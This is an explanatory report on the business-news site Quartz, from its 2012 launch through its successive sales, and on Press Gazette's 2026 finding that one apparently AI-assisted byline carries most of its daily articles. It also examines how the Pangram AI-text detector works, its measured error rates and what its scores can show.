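# Quartz's website and the AI-assisted reporter credited with more than 50 stories a day

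## Quartz from its 2012 launch to its sale in 2025

Quartz is an American business-news website. In October 2026, the journalism trade publication Press Gazette reported in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that the site publishes nearly all its daily news under a single byline. That byline was on at least 52 articles on October 8 alone, and Press Gazette said most of them appeared to be largely AI-generated.

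### The early years

Atlantic Media, which then owned *The Atlantic*, launched Quartz in September 2012. The site had no print edition, was free to read, and was designed first for phones and tablets. It was meant to be a digital counterpart to *The Economist* for a younger business elite, according to Digiday's *Caught in the mushy middle*, a June 2020 account based on interviews with more than 20 people in and around the company. Kevin Delaney, a former *Wall Street Journal* editor, led a staff of 20 journalists. Boeing, Cadillac, Chevron and Credit Suisse were the site's four advertising sponsors.

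Most newsrooms give each reporter a beat, meaning a fixed subject such as health or technology. Quartz organized its reporters around "obsessions", which were narrower subjects that editors could drop when the news moved on. In its style guide's example, Africa's economy is a beat, while Chinese investment there is an obsession. Zach Seward, one of the founders, told Nieman Reports, a journalism magazine, in about early 2017 that Quartz had fewer journalists than the *Financial Times* or the *Journal* and had to choose what to cover. He also said that some subjects didn't fit within a single desk. The spread of mobile phones to the next billion internet users, for example, was a technology, payments and health story. Seward admitted that on bad days "obsession" was only a grander word for beat.

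When Steve Ballmer stepped down from Microsoft in August 2013 and the shares jumped, every business site had the story. Quartz, which did not expect to be first with the news, ran it as "Steve Ballmer just made $625 million by firing himself." An editor from that period told Digiday that the newsroom typically handled breaking news this way, by finding an angle nobody expected. Editors wanted articles to run to fewer than 500 words or more than 800 because they thought the usual newspaper length in between worked badly on a phone. Reporters also made their own charts with a tool that Quartz later opened to the public.

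Quartz's morning newsletter, the Daily Brief, was probably its most imitated product. Editorial newsletters in those years were mostly lists of links back to a website. One Man & His Blog's *Quartz finally burns out* (2025) credits the Daily Brief with helping to start the later newsletter revival, because its makers wrote it to be worth reading on its own. Within about a year of the launch, Seward was meeting readers who loved the email and didn't know Quartz had a website. Fortune (2015) described the same approach in Quartz's charts and Facebook videos, which the company valued in their own right as well as for the traffic they sent to its website. Quartz went on to win awards, including two for general excellence from the Online News Association, according to the Reuters Institute's short biography *Zach Seward*.

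In late 2015, Quartz had 60 editorial staff, who wrote 50 to 60 pieces a day, or about one each, according to Digiday. In 2026, Press Gazette counted roughly the same daily total under one byline.

### Revenue, losses and the first three sales

Quartz was at its largest in 2018, with nearly 250 employees and $35 million in annual revenue. Seward gave these figures in his April 2025 essay *What was Quartz?*, where he also wrote that "Quartz never made money" and that it had lost more than $40 million since 2012. The Nieman Reports profile, however, described Quartz as profitable in 2016. Both accounts can be right. Digiday reported that Quartz announced an operating profit for 2016, its first and only one, and a single year of operating profit is consistent with a six-year loss of $40 million.

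The table below collects the published figures. Those for 2018 and 2019 are from Digiday, and the other revenue figures are from Nieman Lab, a sister publication of Nieman Reports. Most originated with Uzabase, the Japanese business-information company that bought Quartz in 2018. The 2020 and 2021 figures originated with unnamed people who spoke to *The New York Times*, so those two rows are less certain.

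| Year | Revenue | Published result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | $18.6 million | |
| 2016 | $30 million | operating profit, amount not given |
| 2017 | $27.6 million | |
| 2018 | $34.8 million | |
| 2019 | $26.9 million | loss of $18.4 million |
| 2020 | $12.3 million | |
| 2021 | $11.1 million | loss of $6.9 million |

Nearly all of this money came from advertising. Quartz sold large, custom-made ads at high prices, which took a lot of labour and were hard to produce in quantity. The site also relied on referral traffic, meaning readers who follow links from search engines or social platforms. This traffic shrank in January 2018, when Facebook changed its news feed to favour posts by users over posts by publishers. Staff told Digiday that the newsroom had lost its focus by then. Managers wanted more articles, 20 a month from each reporter, and some of the results looked like commodity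 news that any site carried.

Atlantic Media sold Quartz to Uzabase in July 2018, for a final price of $86 million. The new owner tried to build a subscription business, with a paid membership and then, in 2019, a paywall. By the end of April 2020 Quartz had 17,860 paying members, who brought in $118,000 a month, or about $1.4 million a year. That was roughly 5% of its 2019 revenue. The pandemic then reduced advertising, and MediaPost later noted that revenue for the first half of 2020 was $5 million, down from $11.6 million a year earlier. Quartz, which had 188 employees at the end of 2019, cut 80 jobs in May 2020 and closed its offices in London, Hong Kong, San Francisco and Washington.

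In November 2020 Uzabase gave up on Quartz and sold it to Seward, by then its chief executive, and Katherine Bell, its editor-in-chief. Owens called the deal shocking in *Can Quartz become a scrappy media startup?*. Seward paid "next-to-nothing", according to Tobitt's April 2025 Press Gazette article, *G/O Media CEO says future for Quartz ‘extremely bright’*. The article also includes the next owner's fullest reply.

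That owner was G/O Media, a group of websites belonging to the private equity firm Great Hill Partners. By early 2022 Quartz was running out of cash, and Seward and Bell made it known that they preferred a buyer willing to keep everyone. G/O agreed, and in April 2022 it bought Quartz for less than $10 million, under an eighth of the 2018 price. Seward later said that Quartz had roughly 80 staff at that point, including 50 journalists, but a Quartz spokesperson told Nieman Lab at the time that it had around 100. In a memo to employees, Seward (2022) promised that the sale would bring no layoffs, that none were planned for afterwards, and that staff would share more than $1 million in bonuses. Many outside the company did not believe the assurances about layoffs, because G/O had cut jobs after giving similar ones before.

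Three years later the newsroom had about a dozen people. Jim Spanfeller, G/O's chief executive, told Tobitt that Quartz had been a "reporter-led newsroom" where journalists picked their own stories and deadlines, and that this could not work for a whole site. G/O chose the companies and topics and let reporters decide how to cover them. Spanfeller credited the change with a steep rise in page views, though an outside count of visits to the site fell. He did not think G/O had fired many people, and said many had left because they did not want to work that way. Seward also described staff choosing to leave. In extracts published in *Looking back at the history of Quartz* (Roush, 2025), he said that everyone who could quit did so as soon as possible and that the few who stayed suffered for it.

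### The Quartz Intelligence Newsroom

Before G/O bought it, Quartz had worked with AI as a reporting aid. Talking Biz News described an effort to bring machine learning to smaller newsrooms that lacked the means to use it themselves, for example to find patterns in datasets too large for a reporter to read. A journalist still had to turn the findings into a story.

Under G/O, software began to produce articles, starting with those on earnings reports, the regular statements in which companies publish their revenue and profit. Such articles suit automation because the figures arrive in a standard form and the text hardly varies. They ran under the byline "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom". Gizmodo's *Quartz’s New AI Slop Is Regurgitated AI Slop* established that the byline first appeared on a news article on January 23, 2025. That news article combined two other outlets' articles about remarks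 that Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, had made at Davos.

The next day Aftermath's *G/O Media Is Publishing AI Slop Again* broke the story. Aftermath, a small site run by journalists, counted 22 articles under the byline partway through that day. The articles covered earnings, a legal settlement with the Sackler family and a ban on Twitter links in some Reddit communities. Gizmodo counted 20 on a later day.

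In a note under each article, Quartz said that it used generative AI to report on business trends. Generative AI for text is a language model, which produces text from a prompt, such as a source article with instructions to rewrite it. Quartz called the articles "the first phase of an experimental new version of reporting" and warned that it could not guarantee their accuracy. Each article also listed its sources at the top, but Harrison Dupré found in *Quartz Is Publishing AI-Generated Articles Based on Other AI Slop* that the credits were often muddled and that some led to other AI-generated text.

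Several G/O employees had first alerted Aftermath to the articles, and Harrison Dupré, writing for the technology site Futurism, described Quartz's human writers as frustrated and angry. They had some reason to expect trouble, since in 2023 G/O had published an AI-generated chronological list of *Star Wars* titles that was out of order. After the 2025 sale, the GMG Union, which represented the newsroom, accused Spanfeller of loading Quartz up with "AI slop", a common insult for low-quality AI-generated text.

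Aftermath's staff had all worked for G/O, and Gizmodo belonged to it until June 2024. That history may have influenced these critics' contempt for the articles. It is less of a concern with their counts, which are close to each other and which anyone could check on the site.

In his defence, Spanfeller told Tobitt that G/O had been open about running an experiment. He said the earnings reports had been machine-made for years, and that each drew too few readers to justify assigning a reporter, but visitors benefited from having them on the site. For the news articles, he said the aim was a process that "takes away a lot of the drudgery of re-reporting stories", and the quantity was "relatively de minimis".

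The argument about earnings articles is fair. If nobody would have written them otherwise, the software took no work from reporters, and readers who wanted one company's figures could find them. The argument is weaker for the news articles. Spanfeller himself said that people did the work of re-reporting what others had published, and G/O was looking for a way to do it without them. "De minimis" is also hard to square with 22 articles in a day at a publication with a newsroom of about twelve. Spanfeller may have been thinking of readership, but the number of articles was not small. There is no record of how many articles the newsroom published that day, so the software's share is unknown.

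### The sale to Redbrick

On April 4, 2025, about ten weeks into the news part of the experiment, G/O sold Quartz and a shopping site called The Inventory to Redbrick, a Canadian software company. Axios' *Quartz sells again*, which broke the news, counted this as Quartz's fourth change of owner in seven years. The companies did not disclose the price, but Spanfeller said it was "a lot more" than G/O had paid.

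Redbrick wanted only two members of the newsroom. TheWrap's *Quartz Sold by G/O Media to 4th Owner Since 2018* named them as editor-in-chief Dan Hirschhorn and executive editor Sarah Douglass. The other ten or so lost their jobs. The union called the layoffs "a new low" and pointed out that G/O had made them during contract negotiations.

Seward published his essay a few days later. "Quartz is now a zombie brand," he wrote, "which is the most cynical move in media." *What was Quartz* (Malik, 2025) highlights a passage that helps explain this remark, in which Seward says that Quartz had always been its people and that 22 of them were now at *The New York Times*. On that view, a buyer can acquire the name, web address and mailing list and still not have Quartz. Seward blamed G/O, which he said had filled the site with 2000s-style slideshows and AI-generated earnings stories.

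Spanfeller answered that "it was a zombie brand when he sold it to us", and that Quartz would have closed without G/O's money. The second claim is strong, and Seward's own account of the cash shortage supports it. The first is hard to reconcile with Spanfeller's 2022 email announcing the purchase, reprinted in Talking Biz News' *G/O Media CEO*, which called Quartz "one of the marquee business brands" of its kind. Both men have a stake in the dispute, since Seward chose to sell Quartz to Spanfeller's company. Judging by the staff numbers, responsibility is more evenly divided than either man claims. Quartz had already lost about two thirds of its employees, from nearly 250 to roughly 80, before G/O arrived. Under G/O the newsroom shrank by three quarters, from 50 journalists to about a dozen, and nearly all of them lost their jobs in the sale.

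Redbrick's stated plan was mostly about email. A month earlier it had bought Paved, a marketplace where companies such as Uber and Salesforce buy advertising in newsletters. It intended to connect Paved to Quartz to earn more from Quartz's more than one million newsletter subscribers. A mailing list of that size is attractive to a publisher like Quartz, which LinkedIn and then Facebook had cut off from its readers, because it can email subscribers without relying on a social platform.

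Redbrick was vaguer about the website. Its chief executive, Tobyn Sowden, said that the only way for media to survive was "embracing the advancements in innovation". Harrison Dupré, in *Quartz Fires All Writers After Move to AI Slop*, asked the company whether AI was one of those advancements and had received no answer by publication.

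## What Press Gazette reported and what its evidence shows

Redbrick's plans for the website became clearer on October 9, 2026, eighteen months after the sale, when Press Gazette published Rob Waugh's report on the single byline. Waugh counted one day's articles, looked at the homepage, searched two media databases for the byline and ran three articles through an AI text detector, software that estimates from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a passage. Press Gazette emailed Redbrick and several addresses at Quartz but got no answer.

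Press Gazette counted the 52 articles but estimated the daily word total. It inferred that the articles were mostly rewrites and largely AI-generated, partly from the results of a detector it half owns. It criticized only the website, since Quartz's newsletters and a new podcast appeared to contain original journalism.

### One day's articles and one homepage

Press Gazette's best-supported finding is that the byline was on at least 52 articles on October 8. It did not explain how it counted them, but Quartz has a page for each writer that lists their articles with dates, so the count should be easy to repeat.

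Those dates may not all be publication dates. Quartz's author pages show when an article was last updated, which can be much later than when it first appeared. On the page for Simone Stolzoff, who once covered technology for the site, the first 24 articles all have the same date in July 2022, although they plainly cover events from different months. If Waugh counted from a page like this, a few of the 52 could be older articles that Quartz updated that day. The effect is probably small, because short news items rarely need updating days later.

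Press Gazette's headline presents the number as a daily rate, but the article has a count for only one day.

Articles under the byline covered the best dog breeds for children, the energy industry, AI in drug research, share prices and cybersecurity. At most newspapers, several reporters would cover those subjects. Press Gazette put the total length at about 20,000 words a day, again without explaining its method. That averages about 385 words for each of 52 articles, which is believable for short news items. It is also within the 500-word limit that Quartz's early editors set for their shorter pieces, so length alone doesn't distinguish the new articles from the old ones.

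Story lengths vary widely, though. One of the three articles that Press Gazette put through the detector, a feature on technology predictions from the 1990s, is about 9,000 words long on Quartz's site. That is nearly half of the 20,000 words estimated for a whole day, so the estimate is best treated as rough.

The claim that one reporter "mainly" produces the site is based on its homepage. When Waugh looked, almost all the news there carried that reporter's byline. The exceptions were an article by "Quartz Staff" and another by a writer who had joined in May. However, the homepage shows only a selection of the site's articles and changes by the hour.

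Quartz also appears to publish syndicated articles, which another publisher supplies by agreement. Quartz's sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines, includes posts from April 2026 on topics such as whether value investors should buy the stock of Newmark, a property company. Quartz's news articles in the same part of the file have addresses ending in a six-digit date, but the stock posts do not, which suggests that they reached the site by another route. The number of such posts is unknown. If there are many, the byline's share of everything on Quartz could be well below its share of the homepage.

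Counting every article Quartz published over a whole month would show what share is credited to the AI-assisted reporter. Andrey Sergeenkov, an independent researcher, made a similar count for Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site that introduced a byline called "Decrypt Agent" in March 2026 and laid off most of its editorial team in July. According to Press Gazette's *Bots are replacing reporters in cryptocurrency journalism*, 288 of Decrypt's 358 articles in June, or 80%, carried an individual's byline. From October 1 to 29, 174 of 331 did, or 53%, so the share fell while total output hardly changed. Nobody has published such a count for Quartz, although the site's own listings should make one possible.

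### Whether 52 was a normal day

Press Gazette also reported that Muck Rack, a database that tracks media coverage, listed 9,200 articles under the byline. Press Gazette found no journalism under it from before March 2026. Over the roughly 220 days from March 1 to October 8, the output would average about 42 articles a day. Unless Muck Rack's list is incomplete, the October 8 total was about a quarter above that average.

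The true average could be much lower, because the 9,200 items include syndicated copies on sites such as Yahoo and MSN, and versions in several languages. If Muck Rack lists each article twice on average, the byline's output was about 21 articles a day. The average would be higher if Quartz published under the byline only on weekdays. The period had nearly 160 of them, which gives about 58 items per weekday before adjusting for duplicates.

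QOSHE, an aggregator that collects articles by writer, provides a partial check for the spring. It lists the byline's 50 most recent items as of the end of April, with 20 dated April 29 and 27 dated Thursday, April 30. These are minimum counts, since QOSHE may have missed some articles and Thursday may not have been over when the list was made. But those days were probably busier than usual, because many companies publish quarterly results in late April, and 23 of the 50 items were about a company's results or profit forecast.

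| Basis | Articles a day |
| --- | --- |
| Press Gazette's count, October 8 | at least 52 |
| QOSHE, April 29 | at least 20 |
| QOSHE, April 30 | at least 27 |
| Muck Rack's total over all days since March 1 | about 42, including copies |
| Muck Rack's total over weekdays only | about 58, including copies |
| Muck Rack's total over all days, if half are copies | about 21 |

A rise from the twenties in April to the fifties in October, in articles a day, would fit all of these numbers if a fair part of Muck Rack's list is copies. So would a steady 40 or 50 a day, if QOSHE missed about half of the articles. A rise seems somewhat more likely because it doesn't require QOSHE to have missed so many, but there is little evidence. Press Gazette had good grounds to write that Quartz had published thousands of articles under the byline, since more than 3,000 would remain even if Muck Rack listed every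 article three times.

Some retellings go beyond what Press Gazette found. Hobson (2026), a communications writer who had interviewed Quartz's founding editor before the launch, was careful in *Quartz after the obituary*. Hobson described more than 50 stories "in a single day", and added that detectors cannot prove how an article was written and that little is known about Quartz's internal editorial processes. But one online encyclopedia's entry on Quartz puts nearly all the site's articles since March under the byline, extending what Press Gazette saw on one homepage to seven months of articles. It also states as fact who the writer is, where Press Gazette wrote only "appear to be". The claim about the articles may be roughly right, given the size of Muck Rack's list, but Press Gazette didn't report it.

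### The missing biography

Press Gazette noted that the byline has no picture, biography or email address on Quartz. The missing email address seems at odds with Quartz's About page, which, in a copy from November 2025, told readers to tap or click any byline for "that writer's email address, social media accounts, and latest stories."

Biographies apparently disappeared from Quartz's author pages when the site changed its design, including those of writers whom nobody suspects of being machines. Under the current design, the pages for Stolzoff and another writer, Zach Wener-Fligner, both have only initials where a photograph might go, the label "Staff Reporter" and no biography. Yet as late as March 2025 the site had a biography of Stolzoff, which named two universities and three publications that had featured the writer's earlier work, and mentioned a fondness for chocolate chip cookies.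 The About page's promise of email addresses was probably left over from the previous owner, since the page still sent advertisers to G/O Media's website seven months after the sale.

The job title is weak evidence for the same reason. Press Gazette pointed out that Quartz had advertised for a "Staff Reporter", the title that also appears with the byline. But Quartz gives the same title to Stolzoff, whose listed articles are from 2022 or earlier, and to "Quartz Staff", which is not a person. *Quartz seeks a senior reporter* (Roush, 2026) reprinted the February advertisement for a senior reporter, which ends by inviting applicants to become "the next Staff Reporter at Quartz." The title seems to be a default, and it doesn't show whether someone is an employee, a freelancer or neither.

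The missing biography is still a failing, since readers can't find out who wrote what they are reading or contact the writer, but it isn't a sign that Quartz was hiding this particular writer.

The lack of any earlier journalism is more telling. Press Gazette found nothing from before March, and nearly everything that Muck Rack listed came from Quartz or was a copy of a Quartz article. Press Gazette wrote that the person behind the byline appears to be a digital marketing expert. An email to the contact address in Meltwater, another media database, got no response. A new reporter may have no previous articles, but it is unusual for one to start by covering all of business news at dozens of articles a day, and that is hard to explain without a large amount of automation.

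### Who or what produces the articles

A byline is only the name a publisher prints as an article's author. Press Gazette's headline describes "one AI-assisted reporter", which may be accurate, but the articles would look much the same from outside if several people were working under one name, or if a largely automated system were producing and publishing them under a person's name.

The simplest explanation is that one person does the work. A language model can draft a short article in seconds, so someone who picks the sources, prompts the model and reviews the results could produce far more articles than a traditional reporter. Press Gazette thought that some articles had human input in their opening paragraphs, which would fit this explanation. Quartz also seems to have recruited for this kind of work. Press Gazette found another writer who appears to have started in March as a content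 copywriter and lists AI among the skills for the job.

That second recruit could also mean that a team works under the busiest byline. The main argument against this is that Quartz already had a byline for collective work, "Quartz Staff". It appeared on 24 articles between January 27 and March 11, 2026, and on about 168 more by August 2, which is a little over one a day. An editor who wanted to publish a team's output could have used that byline to credit it accurately.

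Publishers don't always choose the honest label, however. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases, includes Brown Brothers Media, a network of sites that the technology publication Futurism investigated. Its owner admitted that until May 2026 the network had used bylines that did not identify real people, some with false credentials. The network then switched to bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team", but Futurism reported that articles that seemed to be fully AI-generated kept appearing under them. Nothing in Press Gazette's report suggests that Quartz invented a name, but the Brown Brothers case shows that a team byline is only moderate evidence about how a publisher uses its individual ones.

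Quartz's own history supports the case for automation. In January 2025, Gizmodo and Aftermath counted about as many stories a day from the openly machine-made "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom" as QOSHE recorded for the new byline in April 2026. Output on this scale therefore doesn't require a reporter, and Quartz had managed it with the language models of nearly two years earlier.

Some of the articles also contain traces of automatic processing. In the feature on 1990s predictions, a sentence about medical imaging mentions "X $TWTR-rays". Software had evidently been adding stock-market symbols after company names, and treated the X in "X-rays" as the social network formerly called Twitter. The streaming service Disney+ became "Disney $DIS+" in the same way. At least one step of publishing was therefore automated, and nobody corrected the result. These errors don't show whether a human or AI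 wrote the articles, because the same tool could have altered a human author's sentence. The MIT Media Lab, a research center whose founder is one of the forecasters in the feature, still shared it on Facebook in June. The lab's website also has an extract from *25 technology predictions from 30 years ago and how accurate they were* under the Quartz byline.

The closest thing to an answer from Quartz is a general statement on its website, which Press Gazette quoted. In it, Quartz says that "AI is central to how Quartz reports, produces, and publishes the news". It says AI tools may, depending on the story, "help draft, structure, and edit copy", make supporting images or "manage entire publishing workflows". Quartz says this happens "always with human editorial oversight from Quartz journalists" but doesn't describe what the oversight involves.

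Read literally, the statement allows for all three arrangements. A single reporter or a team could use a tool that helps draft and edit copy. Software that manages an entire workflow could do much more, perhaps finding a source, rewriting it, adding a picture and symbols, and publishing the article. Quartz does not define "workflow", which might mean only scheduling and formatting. Still, it would be surprising for a publisher to volunteer this description if its software only helped with drafts. The statement makes the automated explanation more believable than the headline's "AI-assisted reporter" would suggest. It doesn't establish that explanation for this byline, because with "may" and "depending on the story", readers can't tell which description applies to which article.

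The statement may also be fairly new. The November 2025 copy of the About page doesn't mention AI, though Quartz could have had a policy elsewhere on the site.

### What would settle it

The best evidence is in Quartz's content management system, the software a newsroom uses to write, edit and publish. Such systems usually record which account created an article, who changed it and when. If one account opened and edited all 52 articles of October 8 during a normal working day, that would point to one person. Edits from several accounts would point to a team. If an automated account created finished articles and a person at most pressed a button, the articles would be machine-written text published under a reporter's name. Drafts and prompts would show how much of each text the person had changed.

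Access records have already helped in one dispute over a byline. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) described how Clickout, which buys up publications and earns money from casino links, kept publishing under the name of Ben Touati, a writer it had made redundant. In July 2026, 28 articles about casinos appeared under Touati's name, with last-updated dates between May 15 and July 14. Clickout had revoked his access on March 9. The dates prove that somebody else was changing the articles under his name, though, as Touati acknowledged, they do not prove who first wrote them.

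Outsiders can't see Quartz's records, but they could learn something from publication times. Quartz's sitemap shows when each page was last changed, to a fraction of a second. Two of the stock posts changed within the same minute, just after midnight UTC on April 2, which looks like an automatic import. Three news articles from April 27 and 28 have times between 13:10 and 14:50 UTC, mid-morning in New York, as one would expect from people at work. But three articles are far too few to judge by, and the sitemap doesn't list their authors. Over several months, a steady flow of stories through nights, weekends and holidays would be evidence against a single person writing them, while regular breaks would be evidence for it. Neither pattern would be conclusive, since editors can schedule articles in advance and software can be set to publish during working hours.

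Quartz or the person named in the byline could answer the question more directly, but as far as news coverage shows, neither had done so by early December 2026. Redbrick had not replied publicly either, and Press Gazette had not issued a correction.

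## AI-assisted or AI-generated

Press Gazette used "AI-assisted" in its headline but wrote further down that the articles "appear to be largely AI-generated". The terms describe different ways of working. An AI-assisted article is one in which a person did a substantial part of the writing or reporting and used AI for the rest. In an AI-generated article, the wording comes wholly or almost wholly from a language model, whoever checked it. In practice there is a scale:

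| How the article is made | Source of the reporting | Source of the wording | Term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reporter writes it and AI corrects the grammar | the reporter | almost all the reporter | AI-assisted |
| AI drafts it from a reporter's notes | the reporter | a language model | disputed |
| AI rewrites another outlet's article and a person edits the opening | the other outlet | mostly a language model | AI-generated |
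| Software picks a source, rewrites it and publishes the result | the other outlet | a language model | AI-generated |

An article that AI drafts from a reporter's notes is hard to classify because it fits both definitions. The reporter may have spent a day in court without writing a sentence of the article. Someone who values the reporting will call it AI-assisted, while someone who wants to know whose words they are reading will call it AI-generated. It is probably better to state that a person did the reporting and AI wrote the text than to argue over the label.

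In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) judge a text's prose separately from its ideas, meaning what its author decided to say. An article that AI drafts from a person's notes has human ideas and AI prose. So does an AI rewrite of another outlet's article, since a human journalist chose what to report. For news, one would also have to ask whether that journalist worked for the outlet that published the AI-written article.

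There is also a dispute over how much AI editing should count. Desai and colleagues treat any text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even in a set of documents where the model typically changed 2% of the words. Pangram, whose detector Press Gazette's tool uses, calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. The same lightly corrected article could therefore be AI prose in one study and human-written in another. Many texts fall in this range. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to change the user's own text.

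If Press Gazette is right that Quartz's articles are mostly rewrites, with some human input in the opening paragraphs, they are AI-generated (the third row of the table). They would be AI-assisted only if the reporter did much more of the reporting or writing than Press Gazette could see.

### The three scores

Press Gazette tested three articles with MadeByHumans, which it launched in September 2026 with Flip-Pay, a Dublin company that builds subscription systems for publishers. A news article about Americans' inflation expectations and the long feature on technology predictions from the 1990s both scored 100% AI-generated. An article about a Google and Unity platform for making video games scored 85.2%, with what Press Gazette called "some AI-assisted human input".

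Detectors define such percentages differently. At GPTZero, a competing detector, the percentage measures confidence, so "100% AI" means full confidence in the label for the whole document, not that AI wrote every sentence. An older version of Pangram also returned a likelihood. Pangram's current guide, *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026), describes the percentage as a share of the text and treats confidence as a separate rating.

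The MadeByHumans scores are very probably shares of the text too. According to AOP's launch announcement, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content* (2026), the tool analyses text with Pangram and can check single sentences. If so, the detector classed 85.2% of the Google and Unity article as AI-generated. In a Quartz article of average length, the other 14.8% would be about 57 words, roughly the length of an opening paragraph. That would match what Press Gazette noticed about the introductions, but it did not publish the sentence-level results or any confidence ratings, so nobody else can check which part the detector classed as human-written.

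### How the detector works

Pangram's detector is a language model retrained to classify text. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how the company built the original version. Pangram started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. For some of these, it had a language model write a counterpart on the same subject, for example by asking the model for a title to fit a human essay and then for an essay to fit that title. Because both texts in a pair have the same subject and form, the classifier has to learn differences in wording.

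Most pairs were too easy to teach the classifier much, so Emi and Spero ran the partly trained classifier on the rest of the human documents and collected its false positives, the human texts it had wrongly labelled as AI. They added these to the training set, each with a new AI counterpart, and trained the classifier again. This is the main reason the detector produces so few false positives.

A classifier that can only label text as human-written or AI-generated works poorly on edited text. If a model paraphrases a reporter's paragraph, every sentence contains the reporter's ideas and the model's phrasing, and nobody can divide the words between them. Thai and colleagues instead measured how much AI editing had changed a text. One of their measures is the share of phrases in the edited version that have no close match in the original. If 70 of 100 phrases have no close match, the score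 is 0.7. They then trained a model to predict that score from the edited version alone, since someone checking a published article rarely has the original.

Pangram's software divides an article into segments and scores each one between 0 and 1. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) documents the May 2026 version, in which a score up to 0.25 counts as human, one of 0.75 or more counts as AI, and those in between count as light or moderate AI assistance. A higher cut-off would mislabel less human writing as AI but miss more AI text. Pangram prefers missing AI text to wrongly flagging human writing, and it tuned an earlier version in the same series so that a false positive was five times less likely than a miss.

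The detection software has no information about how the article was produced. In African Tech Roundup's *The badge says "fully human"*, a writer who had used four AI tools on a piece reported that Pangram rated it 100% human. By the writer's own standard, the rating was correct because the words were human. Conversely, if a reporter did weeks of interviews and let a model write them up, the article would score close to 100% AI.

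### How often it is wrong

Researchers can measure false positives well, because any text from before ChatGPT is almost certainly human. Misses are harder to measure because researchers have to generate the AI texts themselves, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *How This Small Startup Achieved a Near-Perfect Record Against AI Slop* points out, and people who want to hide their use of AI may work harder to disguise it than researchers do.

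The University of Chicago brief *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) report that Pangram's false-positive rate in the Chicago study was 0.08%, and they ran their own check on newspaper opinion pieces from before ChatGPT. In 2026, *Synthetic Sources?* ran tests on a mixture of texts that included news articles, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* on research abstracts, and *SnapJudge* on mathematical proofs.

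| Test of Pangram | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russell and colleagues, opinion pieces | 5 of 5,029 | |
| *Synthetic Sources?*, mixed texts | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| *Large Language Model Turnover*, abstracts | 1 of 5,000 | 26.5% to 45.2%, depending on field |
| *SnapJudge*, proofs | 1 passage, as AI-assisted | about 68% |
| Desai and colleagues, 24 sets of documents | 0 of 9,687 | about 3% |

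Pangram employees co-wrote two of these studies, Russell's and Desai's, but the false-positive rates in the others are about as low. Miss rates vary far more. For the abstracts, which were human texts rewritten by AI, the miss rate depended strongly on which model had rewritten them. New models are a recurring problem, and in May 2026 Pangram acknowledged that it had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human.

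A flag from this detector is therefore much more informative than a clean result. If it had labeled the three Quartz articles as human-written, that would have been weak evidence that a person wrote them.

Pangram's middle labels are less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on essays written before ChatGPT and found a much higher false-positive rate when "mixed" results counted as AI use. So the 85.2% is good evidence that a model wrote most of the Google and Unity article, but weaker evidence about how much of the rest was human.

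### From a flag to a probability

A false-positive rate of 0.1% does not mean that a flagged article has a 99.9% chance of being AI-generated. That chance also depends on the base rate, which is the share of AI-generated articles among those tested. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of AI articles that the detector catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then

chance that a flagged article is AI-generated = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

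If 1,000 of 20,000 articles (5%) are AI-generated, a detector that catches 97% of them flags 970. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 19 of the 19,000 human-written articles. Of the 989 flagged articles, 970 (98%) are therefore AI-generated. The table gives this percentage for other assumptions, always with a detection rate of 97%.

| Base rate | 0.1% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
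| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 91% | 49% | 16% |
| 5% | 98% | 84% | 51% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The columns with more false positives matter because business news is often formulaic. Masrour and colleagues put Pangram's false-positive rate on news at 0.03%, but they warn that "templated or automated writing" is more prone to false positives. An article on a monthly Federal Reserve survey is close to a template, even when a person writes it. The true rate for such articles is unknown, and 5% is a deliberately high guess.

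The bottom row is the most realistic for Quartz. The base rate should be at least 50% for a publisher that calls AI "central" to how it reports and publishes, and that prints one byline on 52 articles in a day. Even on the harsh guess, a flagged article is then 95% likely to be AI-generated. If the detector caught only 60% of AI articles, the middle figure in that row would fall only from 99% to 98%.

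### Why three flags are worth little more than one

The three articles have the same byline and publisher, they went through at least some of the same publishing software, and Press Gazette tested them all with the same detector. If something in the writer's style or Quartz's format causes the detector to wrongly flag one article, it will probably wrongly flag the others too. For three unrelated human articles, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make the chance of three false flags 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. But if there is a 1% chance that the shared style or format misleads the detector, the chance of three false flags is also about 1%, which is ten million times higher.

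The articles are at least of different types. Even if the detector misclassifies formulaic market news, that wouldn't explain the score of the long feature on technology predictions. If Press Gazette submitted the feature's full text, the detector must have classed every segment as AI.

Running the articles through a second detector would help only if it made different errors from the first. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) judged that the commercial Pangram 4 and a free version of Pangram make errors too similar for the two to count as separate readings. GPTZero would be a better choice. When Russell and colleagues gave it 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, it detected AI use in 392, or 78%.

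Quartz published thousands of business articles before 2022. Running a few hundred of them through MadeByHumans as a control would be even more useful, because it would show how often MadeByHumans flags human writing in that genre. The usual control for an individual writer is their own older work, but Press Gazette found none.

The scores also can't show what share of the thousands of articles under the byline is AI-generated. Press Gazette didn't explain how it picked the three articles it tested, and a journalist looking for AI text may well test the most suspicious ones first. Even a random sample of three would be weak evidence, because if only half of the articles were AI-generated, all three would be AI-generated one time in eight.

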